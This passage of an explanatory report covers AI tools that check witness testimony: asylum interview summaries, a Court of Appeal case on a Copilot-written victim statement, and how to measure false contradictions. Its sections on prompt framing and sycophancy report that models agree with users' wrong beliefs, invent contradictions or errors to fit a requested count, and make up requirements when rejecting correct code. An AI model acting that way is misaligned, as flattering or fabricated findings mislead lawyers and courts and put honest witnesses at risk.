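Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group to measure the tool's effect. They upheld similar proportions in both, and none of the problems they found related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that specialists have already checked, but no official used the faulty 9%, so their effect on decisions wasn't tested. The evaluation gives neither the sample size nor the proportions upheld, so it is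 hard to judge how large an effect the reviewers could have missed.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Norris (2026) announced that the tool had become operational on 27 April. Asked how the Home Office would stop officials from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up a way to collect feedback. The answer does not mention specialists checking each summary first, as they had in the pilot. If the error rate were unchanged, about 9% of summaries would reach officials with something wrong or missing.

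Five weeks later, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) called for the government to suspend the tool. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation that had published a legal opinion calling such tools likely unlawful. Alsherif and Deen object that applicants are not told about the AI and cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews, and that officials do not have to check the summaries against the original material.

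That last claim and the minister's answer can both be true, because an official can read a whole transcript, as the rules require, without checking each sentence of the summary against it. Letting applicants see the summary would be a useful extra check, since they are well placed to notice changes to their answers, though they would need time and often an interpreter.

### *R v Gibson* and the police pause

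In *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal in England considered a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. A police officer had produced it with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He wanted it to meet the sentencing guideline's test for higher harm and to make the judge weep.

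The offender had received 44 months in prison for wounding or serious injury, threats with a blade and criminal damage. He argued on appeal that the prosecution should not have relied on the statement. The court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that nobody should ever use a statement prepared this way in a criminal case, but it rejected this ground of appeal. The sentencing judge had relied on only a few facts from the statement, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said these things in her interview, so the court was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them.

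The court could separate her evidence from Copilot's rhetoric because it had both the original interview and the officer's instructions. Without them, the statement would have looked like her own account, and any difference between its wording and her later testimony would have counted against her.

By 25 August 2026, before the judgment, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* attributes the instruction to fears that convincing but false content could compromise legal proceedings. Alex Murray, who heads the national centre PoliceAI, said forces needed to slow down and have such systems properly assessed, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). The same article reports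 that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, but prosecutors had not charged the detective by late August.

Police are still adopting AI. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (10 June 2026) promoted PoliceAI, which is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with a national rollout planned for 2027. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) also announced a centre to help forces adopt Copilot, the product that the officer in *Gibson* misused. Checking systems will therefore probably have to process more AI-written records, even if forces stop using AI for witness statements.

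### Tracing a conflict to its earliest source

Every time someone rewrites an account, there is another chance to change it. If the steps have error rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for each detail, the errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, then

*P*(detail changed) = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)…

Suppose software transcribes an interview with a 2% error rate, an officer turns the transcript into a statement with a 15% error rate, as in Milne and colleagues' sample, and an LLM summarises the statement with a 5% error rate. About 21% of the details in the summary would then differ from what the witness said. Comparing her testimony with the recording instead would remove all three sources of error.

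A checking system should trace both conflicting statements to their earliest available sources, compare those sources, and state how each was made. If the conflict disappears, someone introduced it later. If it remains, knowing how the sources were made tells the reader what kind of mistake could still explain it.

| The cleaner's record | How it was made | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Call note: she left at eight | A call handler typed it | The recording of the call |
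| Door log: her badge entered at 21:40 | A reader stored the badge number and clock time | Camera footage and a check of the clock |
| First statement: she spoke to nobody | An officer wrote it after an interview | The recording, including the officer's question |

Tracing sources also prevents double counting. If an officer copies "eight" from the call note into a report, and an LLM then summarises the report, three documents disagree with the cleaner. A system that treated them as independent would count three contradictions against her, when all three could come from one typing mistake.

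The system should not always prefer the earliest source. A witness may read her draft statement, notice that she gave the wrong day, and correct it before signing. The recording shows what she first said, but the signed statement is closer to what she believes. The system should report both versions and, if the file shows it, who made the change and when.

People can be wrong about where a record came from. West Midlands Police used intelligence about disorder at a football match that never took place. According to a letter that Calder and colleagues quote, the chief constable had understood that the information came from a Google search, but later wrote that Copilot had produced it. Police Professional warns that asking an AI system how it reached an answer doesn't necessarily provide an audit trail, because the system may generate the explanation afterwards. A saved copy of the instructions,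 the input and the first output is better evidence.

EFF, an American digital rights group, concluded in July 2025 that there was no meaningful way to audit how police used Draft One, because the software did not keep the first draft. A reader could not tell which sentences came from the software and which from the officer. If the body-camera footage survives, a checker can compare the report with that instead.

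Some authorities want people to disclose AI use. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing it in written narratives. For civil trials in England and Wales, the law firm Reed Smith describes a proposed declaration that AI has not generated or rephrased a witness's evidence. The proposal exempts transcription tools, so a signed declaration would not rule out transcription errors.

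When no earlier source survives, the system should report this and treat the conflict as unresolved if an ordinary recording mistake could explain it. The cleaner's call note is such a case if nobody kept the audio. If the audio exists and she says "nine" on it, the call handler's mistake caused the only contradiction among her six comparisons.

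## How AI systems invent contradictions

Software that compares a witness's testimony with the records can report a contradiction even when the two agree. It may quote words that nobody said, or quote two passages accurately but misinterpret them. People call both mistakes hallucination, but the two need different checks.

### Made-up text and misread text

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI tools for legal research and counts an answer as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. Sellers have used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A link to a real case doesn't help a lawyer if the court decided the opposite of what the tool reports.

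*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes answers that conflict with the material in the prompt from answers that conflict with the model's training data or with the facts of the world. A tool that compares testimony receives the witness's statements in its prompt, so it must first report them accurately. If a cleaner said she left at "about nine" and the tool reports that she said 21:14, it has misstated her testimony, even if she did leave at 21:14.

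Searching her statement will expose made-up text, but not a wrong judgement about real text. For example, an AI system might quote "about nine" and the 21:14 log entry correctly, but wrongly call them a contradiction. Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than invented legal cases because they are harder to spot.

### Seven routes to a false contradiction

The examples below come from the cleaner's case, with a second guard, an officer's question and a user's request added.

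| Route | What the file contains | What the system reports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | She doesn't say which door she used; the log is for the front door | She said "I left by the back door", but the log shows the front |
| Wrong witness | She calls the van white, and her colleague calls it grey | She changed the van from white to grey |
| Dropped qualifier | She left "about nine"; the log has 21:14 | She left at nine, but the log has 21:14 |
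| Two people merged | The early guard spoke to her; the late guard spoke to no cleaners | The guard both spoke to her and did not |
| Silence read as denial | Her first statement doesn't mention a ladder | She first said there was no ladder |
| Passage cut from its context | Asked whom she spoke to near the van, she says "nobody" | She spoke to nobody all evening, then spoke to the guard |
| Leading prompt | The user asks for "the three contradictions" | The call note, plus the ladder and "about nine" to make three |

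A system can also create a conflict when it infers something no document states, such as the order of events or how two witnesses are related. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models ten relationships within a family of 11 people and asked for the rest. On their measure of inconsistency, where 0% is perfect, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 2% and GPT-4o about 14%. DeepSeek-R1 made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. Newer models probably do better, but if a flag depends on a timeline the system built, the reader needs to know which entries came from documents.

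The same problem arises when a system summarises two interviews and compares the summaries. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote when describing people and things from memory. That rate doesn't apply to summaries, because summarising a document is easier than writing from memory, but two summaries can still differ where the interviews did not.

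### Early tests of legal AI

Dahl and colleagues asked four models more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases, using 5,000 cases from each of the three court levels. On direct questions with checkable answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. One task tested for invented quotations by asking for any quotation from a named case and comparing the answer with the court's opinion. But the models had to answer from memory, whereas a tool that checks testimony is given the statement, so these results are weak evidence of how often such a tool would misquote a witness.

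Magesh and colleagues tested commercial products that search a legal database before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They asked each product 202 questions in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in more than one in six answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in about one in three. GPT-4, which had no database, hallucinated 43% of the time, according to a chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use, and the products have changed since.

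The examples are more useful here than the rates, because several match the ways a system can arrive at a false contradiction. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it credited the court with recognising players' intellectual property, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. With testimony, the same mistake would attribute one witness's statement to another.

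The tool also reported that one Supreme Court decision did not mention an earlier case, although the court had expressly relied on it. If a tool wrongly reported that the cleaner never mentioned the guard, a cross-examiner could use that false omission against her.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers, even though the documents it retrieved often seemed relevant.

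Both studies tested statements about law. Comparing facts within a case file is a different task, because the file may contain dozens of speakers, none of them authoritative, and much of it is unedited speech. Magesh and colleagues list deposition summaries among the tasks that still needed a benchmark.

### PARCEL and the problem of silence

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to checking testimony. Its benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. For each claim, a model reads the whole decision and classifies the claim as supported by the text, refuted by it, or lacking enough information for either. These categories correspond to the three NLI labels.

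The table pools results from seven models. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, though it had also extracted the example claims that Demir and Canbaz used to build the benchmark. The least accurate, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 81% of the time.

| What the decision does | Model answers "supported" | Model answers "refuted" | Model answers "not found" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
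| Refutes the claim | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Does not settle the claim | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

Models invented a contradiction 2.0% of the time when the decision supported the claim and 5.4% of the time when it was silent, which is direct evidence that they sometimes read silence as denial. They read silence as support almost three times as often as they read it as denial. With testimony, reading silence as support could hide a gap in a witness's account.

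The models differed widely, which the pooled figure does not show. Demir and Canbaz's results imply that Gemini 3 Flash answered "refuted" for about 1% of the claims that the decision did not settle, and GLM-4.7 for about 11%. Yet GLM-4.7 also recognised 99% of the real contradictions, more than any other model, so a test that contained only planted contradictions would have ranked it first.

The unsupported claims were hard to recognise because Demir and Canbaz had a model write them to sound plausible and match the court's vocabulary. Most silences in a case file are easier to recognise. But each model had to check only one claim against one decision, while a case file can run to thousands of pages. PARCEL shows that models can check a claim against a whole court opinion, but it does not show that they can keep track of several witnesses across a file.

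Some errors came from models using outside knowledge. One decision gave only the section number of a traffic offence, and models often accepted a claim that described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident. The description was legally correct but did not appear in the decision. Similarly, a model could assume that only the cleaner used her badge, and treat the door log as proof that she went back in.

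### Prompts that expect contradictions

A lawyer preparing a cross-examination often asks for the contradictions in a witness's account, which assumes that there are some. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how such an assumption affects the simpler task of finding language errors in 123 short passages, each containing three to seven errors.

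Yang first compared the prompt "Does this text have errors?" with "This text has errors—find them." Two of the six models reported about half an error more per passage with the second wording, and the others did not change significantly. Stating a number of errors in the prompt had a much larger effect. One prompt overstated the true count by two, and another understated it by two. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, nearly the full difference of four, but the two Gemini models hardly changed.

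When asked neutrally about one passage, GPT-4o reported a single real error. When told there were six, it repeated that error and added five unsupported ones, including four spaces that weren't in the text. A lawyer who asks for five contradictions in a witness's testimony may likewise get five, regardless of how many there are. Yang did not test passages without errors, where asking for errors could have a larger effect. Neutral wording doesn't fully prevent false reports, since GPT-5.4 reported about seven more errors per passage than the human annotator even when the prompt only asked whether there were any.

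Asking a model to explain and fix faults can also make it report more of them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short computer programs met their written requirements. On one set of correct programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% when it only had to answer yes or no, but 73% when the prompt also told it to explain and fix any fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error rate rose from 26% to 36%. But both models also accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer prompt.

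Across all the models, about 14% of the wrong rejections relied on a requirement the model had made up. The equivalent with testimony would be inventing a rule that an honest witness mentions a ladder the first time she describes a van. If models treat testimony as they treat code, it would be safer to settle whether there is a contradiction before asking for cross-examination questions.

Defining contradiction in the prompt helps. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compares two prompts for finding contradictions in companies' privacy policies, only one of which explained what counts as a genuine contradiction. With the explanation, the share of flags that were real rose from 17% to 25% for a Gemini model and from 9% to 26% for a GPT model, so about three flags in four were still false. Without the explanation, one false flag came from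 WhatsApp's policy, which named its Irish company as the provider for European users but sent privacy enquiries to its American one. The two companies have similar names, so the error resembles treating two guards as one person.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's question may also contain a mistake about the witness. Dahl and colleagues tested how models respond to false premises by asking when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it never overruled, and by asking about dissents that judges never wrote. The models often supplied an answer. Llama 2 usually rejected the premise, but often by claiming that a real case or judge did not exist.

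The wording of a question can affect whether a model accepts a falsehood. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small model, on the same 25 falsehoods worded in different ways. The model gave one wrong answer when asked leading questions, but 18 when the questions assumed the falsehood and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". "Did the cleaner hide her conversation with the guard?" therefore seems a safer prompt than "Why did the cleaner hide her conversation with the guard?", though a much stronger model might handle both.

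Models may also change a correct answer because the user has expressed an opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 64% of the time across seven model families.

In legal work, the user's opinion may be a whole theory of the case. In *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, models sometimes started from the client's version of events and found or invented legal support for it. Similarly, if a lawyer begins by telling a model that "the cleaner is covering for someone," the model may find or invent contradictions in the cleaner's testimony to support that theory.

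Official-looking text can mislead a model too. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a test that added misleading authorities to legal questions. A 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model scored 13.4%, lower than the 20.3% of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. A police report stating that the cleaner "changed her account" could similarly mislead a system that reads it before her interviews.

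Other results are more reassuring. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected false premises, and that sycophancy contributed to no more than 6% of any legal product's hallucinated answers. In an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), users suggested a wrong hypothesis before an AI agent searched for evidence. The suggestion's effect varied by model, and the researchers detected none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice made people more accurate on average, though it doesn't rule out harm in other settings, which may include preparing a cross-examination.

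Telling a model to look for evidence against its own hypothesis has had mixed success. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), 11 models tried to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether they fitted. The models often proposed sets that would confirm their guess. With instructions that discouraged this, they found the rule 56% of the time, up from 42%. But in the search experiment, agents that opened more of the opposing evidence did not necessarily give better answers. Asking a system to find a reading that reconciles two passages is worth trying, but the system may not weigh that reading properly.

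### What a mechanical check can catch

Ordinary software can catch some false contradictions without using another AI model.

| Route | Mechanical check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Search the source for the exact words | Whether the transcript is accurate |
| Wrong witness | Compare the name in the flag with the speaker label | Whether the label is right |
| Dropped qualifier | Look for "about", "I think" and similar words beside the quotation | Whether the qualifier removes the conflict |
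| Two people merged | Compare full names, badge numbers and shifts | Whether "the guard" is the same man |
| Silence read as denial | Require a quotation from each side | Whether the quoted words deny anything |
| Passage cut from its context | Display the question and the surrounding sentences | Whether they change the meaning |
| Leading prompt | Repeat the comparison with neutral wording | Which answer is right if they differ |

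The search for a quotation should be exact, apart from punctuation and spacing. Dahl and colleagues accepted approximate matches, which was reasonable for testing whether a model remembered an opinion. With testimony, approximate matching could accept "I did go back in" as a quotation of "I did not go back in".

A page number is a poor substitute for a quotation. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it. They had swapped some columns and rows, so that facts appeared under the wrong heading or beside the wrong document. The model missed both swaps, leaving 40 wrong cells undetected, and cited page numbers to support them. If each row had held one witness's testimony, the model would have approved statements attributed to the wrong witness.

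A second AI model is better at some checks than at others. In PARCEL, the models correctly judged 97% of claims with an altered condition, 91% of those with a swapped name, and 86% of those that confused the majority's view with a dissent, but only 72% of those that cited a case the decision never mentioned. A plain text search would do well on these false citations, because the name of the cited case isn't in the decision. It would do worse with qualifiers, because a word list that includes "about" may not include "nineish". A system can therefore use text search to check quotations and names, and a model to check meaning.

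Using several models would catch more errors. All seven models were wrong about only eight of PARCEL's claims, although at least three were wrong about 290. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they could share an assumption, such as the one about the cleaner's badge.

A false contradiction can pass every mechanical check. A flag can quote "nobody" and "I spoke to the guard" exactly, name the right witness, and show the officer's question beside her answer, but someone still has to decide whether she meant "nobody" to include the guard.

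## How to measure false contradictions

A reader can judge a single flag by comparing the two passages. To measure how often a tool is wrong, testers must run it on many items whose correct answers they already know and count four outcomes: correct flags (*TP*), false contradictions (*FP*), missed contradictions (*FN*) and items correctly left unflagged (*TN*).

### Four rates

| Rate | Formula | Question |
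|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*) | How often does the tool flag something that is not a contradiction? |
| Recall | *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) | What share of the real contradictions does it find? |
| Precision | *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) | When it flags something, how likely is the flag to be right? |
| False flags per hundred pages | 100 × *FP* / pages | How many false alarms will a reader have to deal with? |

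The false-positive rate matters most to a witness who has not contradicted herself, because it determines her risk of a false flag. A lawyer or judge looking at a flag needs to know the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The two measures are easy to confuse, but a tool can have a low false-positive rate even when most of its flags are wrong.

### Why the base rate matters

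The base rate is the share of compared items that really are contradictions. Suppose a tool has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It checks 1,000 details, of which 34 are contradictions, the same share as in Krix and colleagues' experiment with police students.

- It flags 80% of the 34 contradictions, which is about 27 correct flags.
- It flags 5% of the other 966 details, which is about 48 false ones.
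- Its precision is 27 / (27 + 48), or 36%.

Almost two thirds of the flags are false. If the 1,000 details fill 80 pages, that is about 60 false flags per hundred pages. The tool still gives the right answer for 94.5% of the details, which a seller could advertise as its accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right for 96.6%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

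precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Solving this for *f* gives the false-positive rate needed for a chosen precision *P*:

*f* = *rb*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *b*))

To reach 90% precision in the example, *f* has to be about 0.3%, or three false flags among the 966 details. PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, wrote in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that methods for matching fingerprints, bullets and similar evidence should certainly have a false-positive rate below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower. A rate of 5% is much too high for comparing testimony.

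The next table gives the precision of a tool with 80% recall.

| Base rate | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 73% |
| 3.4% | 36% | 74% | 90% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.6% |

The last row matters because about half the items in many test sets are contradictions. A tool could have 94% precision on such a test and 36% on a real statement, even if it judged individual details equally well in both.

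*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports a drop of this kind on a similar task, finding pairs of questions that mean the same thing. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, judged 84% of pairs correctly on a roughly balanced test. It was then used to search all possible pairs, of which only about one in 190,000 was a real match. With the threshold set to find a fifth of the matches, 2.5% of the pairs it picked were real. Contradictions in a case file are much more common than that, and current models are far better, but the share of flagged pairs that are real still falls as real contradictions become rarer.

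According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), how often any diagnostic test makes each kind of error depends on its accuracy, the base rate and the threshold for a positive result. A tool's operator can usually change only the threshold. Raising it removes false flags but also some correct ones, so a seller who quotes a false-positive rate should give the recall at the same threshold.

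### Rates per pair, per detail and per document

An error rate also depends on what the testers count. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for contradictions in workplace policies. They tested it on 100 documents from a local government, split into 1,755 clauses. With GPT-5.1 doing the final check, it raised 76 correct flags and five false ones. Dividing those five by different totals gives very different rates.

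| Five false flags divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| All 1.5 million possible pairs of clauses | 0.0003% |
| The 1,755 clauses | 0.3% |
| The 214 wrong pairs that reached the final check | 2.3% |
| The 100 documents | 5% |
| The 81 flags | 6% |

All five results are correct, but anyone who read only the first would think the system almost perfect.

The difference can be just as large for a witness. The second statements in Krix and colleagues' experiment had about 120 details each. If a tool compares each detail only with the matching part of an earlier statement, a false-positive rate of 0.3% produces an average of 0.4 false flags per statement. If it compares each detail with all 120 in the earlier statement, it makes 14,400 comparisons, and the same rate per pair produces an average of 43 false flags.

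Small rates per detail also add up over a whole statement. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a consistent statement with *m* details is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If a tool falsely flags 0.3% of details, it will flag at least one false contradiction in 30% of consistent statements with 120 details. This is true even of the tool with 90% precision in the earlier example. To keep that share down to 5%, the rate per detail would have to be about 0.04%. A seller should therefore report the share of consistent statements with any false flag, as well as the rate per detail.

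### Whether the tool cites the right passages

A yes-or-no score for a whole file can hide false contradictions. The cleaner's file contains one real contradiction, between her "about nine" and the call note's "eight". If a tool reports a contradiction but wrongly cites the ladder, the score still counts its answer as correct.

Tan and colleagues address this problem with three measures in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. *E* is the set of passages that really conflict, and *Ê* is the set the tool cites.

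- Evidence hit is 1 if *Ê* includes every passage in *E*, and 0 otherwise.
- Evidence precision is the share of the cited passages that belong to *E*.
- Evidence recall is the share of the passages in *E* that the tool cites.

Suppose the cleaner's file has 12 passages. A tool might give any of these answers:

| Passages cited | Hit | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About nine" and the call note | 1 | 100% | 100% |
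| "About nine" and the 21:14 exit | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Only the call note | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| The van and the ladder | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All 12 passages | 1 | 17% | 100% |

No single column is enough to judge a tool, because a tool can score a hit every time by citing the whole file and can get perfect evidence precision by citing only one of the two conflicting passages. The second row is a false contradiction even though half of its evidence is right, so the simplest rule for testimony is to count a flag as correct only if it cites both conflicting passages and no others.

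Tan and colleagues also connect these measures to recall. Multiplying a tool's recall by its hit rate on the documents it correctly flags gives the share of inconsistent documents in which it both flags the problem and cites the right evidence. In one of their tests, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the documents with a planted inconsistency and cited the planted sentence in 70% of those, so it did both in only 54%.

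These measures leave out consistent documents, which have no right passages to cite, so testers still need the false-positive rate.

Testers also need a strict rule for deciding when a cited passage matches the right one. Tan and colleagues accept sentences with sufficiently similar wording, and Sami and colleagues accept clauses if the words they share make up more than 35% of the shorter clause. These rules are practical for policies but too loose for testimony, where a single "not" can change the meaning, so testers should identify each passage by its page and line.

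Sami and colleagues also leave some wrong flags out of their count of false positives. They planted contradictory clauses in real policies, and their system sometimes paired a planted clause with an unrelated original one. They treat these pairs as side effects of the planting. A test of testimony tools should count such errors, because a witness whose statement is paired with an unrelated one faces a false contradiction, even if the tool was right to flag the statement as odd.

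### What the test set should contain

The most important part of a test set is the files with no contradictions. Many honest witnesses produce such files, and every contradiction flagged in one is false. Some of these files should include documents about other people or other nights, because real case files do. Sami and colleagues similarly added 29 irrelevant documents to their local-government collection.

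The set also needs hard negatives, items that look like contradictions but are not. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, suggests an easy way to make them that also works with testimony. If a model flags an error in a sentence, contributors can correct the error and run the model again. If it still flags an error, it is wrong about the corrected sentence and may never have detected the real error.

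| Kind of difference | Contradiction | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | "I left at nine exactly"; the log has 21:14 | "I left about nine"; the log has 21:14 |
| Omission | "A knife and nothing else"; later, "a knife and a bag" | "A knife"; later, "a knife and a bag" |
| Added detail | "Its roof was bare"; later, "it had a ladder on the roof" | "I saw a van"; later, "it had a ladder on the roof" |
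| Reported speech | "The bar was shut"; a receipt shows it was open | "My brother told me the bar was shut"; the same receipt |
| Exception nearby | "I never drive at night"; a speeding ticket from 23:00 | "I never drive at night, except to collect my son"; the same ticket, with him in the car |

A tool should flag the middle column but not the last. If it flags both, it may be reacting to the topic or to any difference between the accounts. The other kinds of apparent contradiction, including differences in specificity, person, time, vantage point and translation, need pairs too.

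Ordinary, unrelated passages belong in the test set as well. The models that Mussmann and colleagues tested sometimes matched questions with almost nothing in common, such as one about seasonal affective disorder and one about puberty. A test with only hard negatives would miss these mistakes.

A tool's false-positive rate depends on the mixture of easy and hard items. Suppose a tool flags 5% of hard negatives and 0.1% of ordinary items. If hard negatives make up half of the test's non-contradictory items, the tool's false-positive rate is 2.6%. In a case file where they make up a tenth, it is 0.6%. With the earlier recall and base rate, precision would be 52% for the first mixture and 83% for the second. Testers should report a separate rate for each class, so that a police force or law firm can weight the rates to match its own files. The test set can then include extra contradictions and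 hard negatives without giving a misleading precision, as long as testers recalculate precision for a realistic base rate.

#### Planted and real conflicts

Most tests rely on planted contradictions, because testers then know where the contradictions are. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations, in which 87% of the conflict cases were artificial. The person who plants a contradiction chooses its type and wording, and may make it clearer than a real one. In *CLASH*'s local-government documents, recall was 12 to 22 percentage points lower for contradictions the researchers rated subtle than for obvious ones.

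Real contradictions are harder to collect, and testers can mistake them for errors by the tool. *CLASH* found several conflicts that were already in the policies. For example, two rules at the University of South Florida require different forms for the same discrimination report. A test that treated every original clause as consistent would have counted a flag on those rules as false. When Mussmann and colleagues checked 100 apparent false positives by hand, the model was wrong in 92% of those drawn at random but only 72% of those involving similar questions. Testers should therefore read the supposed false flags themselves before publishing a false-positive rate.

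Reviewers may disagree about what they read. Sami and colleagues list two university rules on pay as a contradiction. One requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive a rise, and the other guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the rises they missed. Both rules can hold if the employee gets the money after returning to work. Under the strict definition needed for testimony, this is only an apparent contradiction, even though the researchers checked it by hand.

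Several experts should label each item separately, without seeing the tool's answer. At least one should have experience defending witnesses, and so be used to looking for readings that reconcile two passages. If the experts disagree, the item should go in a third group, "unsettled", with the tool's flag rate for that group reported separately. Removing disputed items would make the test easier than reviewing real testimony, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

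#### Prompts and settings

Testers should run every consistent file with a neutral prompt ("Do these accounts contradict each other?") and a leading one ("Find the contradictions in these accounts"). These files contain no contradictions, so any extra flags under the leading prompt are false, and counting them measures the harm done by the wording.

Researchers sometimes use leading prompts on purpose. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model a summary is inconsistent with its source, so that the model will find as many problems as possible for people to filter. The paper also defines an inconsistency as anything the source cannot verify. Under that definition, the cleaner's ladder would count as an inconsistency because her first statement does not mention one.

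The false-positive rate also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), GPT-4.1 often flagged correct medical sentences as errors when the prompt had no examples. Adding examples chosen to suit each case cut the rate substantially. A published rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a company that changes either one needs to repeat the test.

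PCAST's rules for testing forensic methods would suit these tools. Researchers should settle the design before they see any results, people with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should repeat it. PCAST also warns against estimating error rates from casework. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the agency knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. He had assumed that every mistake came to light, as does a seller who estimates a tool's error rate from customer complaints.

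The US Department of Justice rejected PCAST's recommendations. It disputes PCAST's claim that the only way to validate a method based on human judgement is to have examiners judge many samples with known answers. But even if other evidence can show that a method is valid, a seller who wants to quote an error rate still has to measure it.

PCAST also explains how inconclusive results can make an error rate look too low. Suppose a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. Its false-positive rate looks like 1%, but all ten of its definite answers were wrong. The error rate of a checking tool that often declines to answer could look too low for the same reason, so testers should report how often the tool declines and calculate its error rate only from the items it answers.

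### How many items the test needs

A test with no false flags does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent consistent items is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide for small medical trials, gives the exact solution:

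*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For all but very small tests this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Consistent items with no false flags | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A tool has to check about 1,000 consistent items without a false flag before its users can be reasonably confident that its false-flag rate is no higher than 0.3%.

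Small tests can be misleading. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested whether models would wrongly report faults in correct database queries. Two models never did, while another did so 47% of the time. But with only 15 queries, even a model that made no false reports could have a true false-report rate as high as 18%. The differences between the models were not statistically significant.

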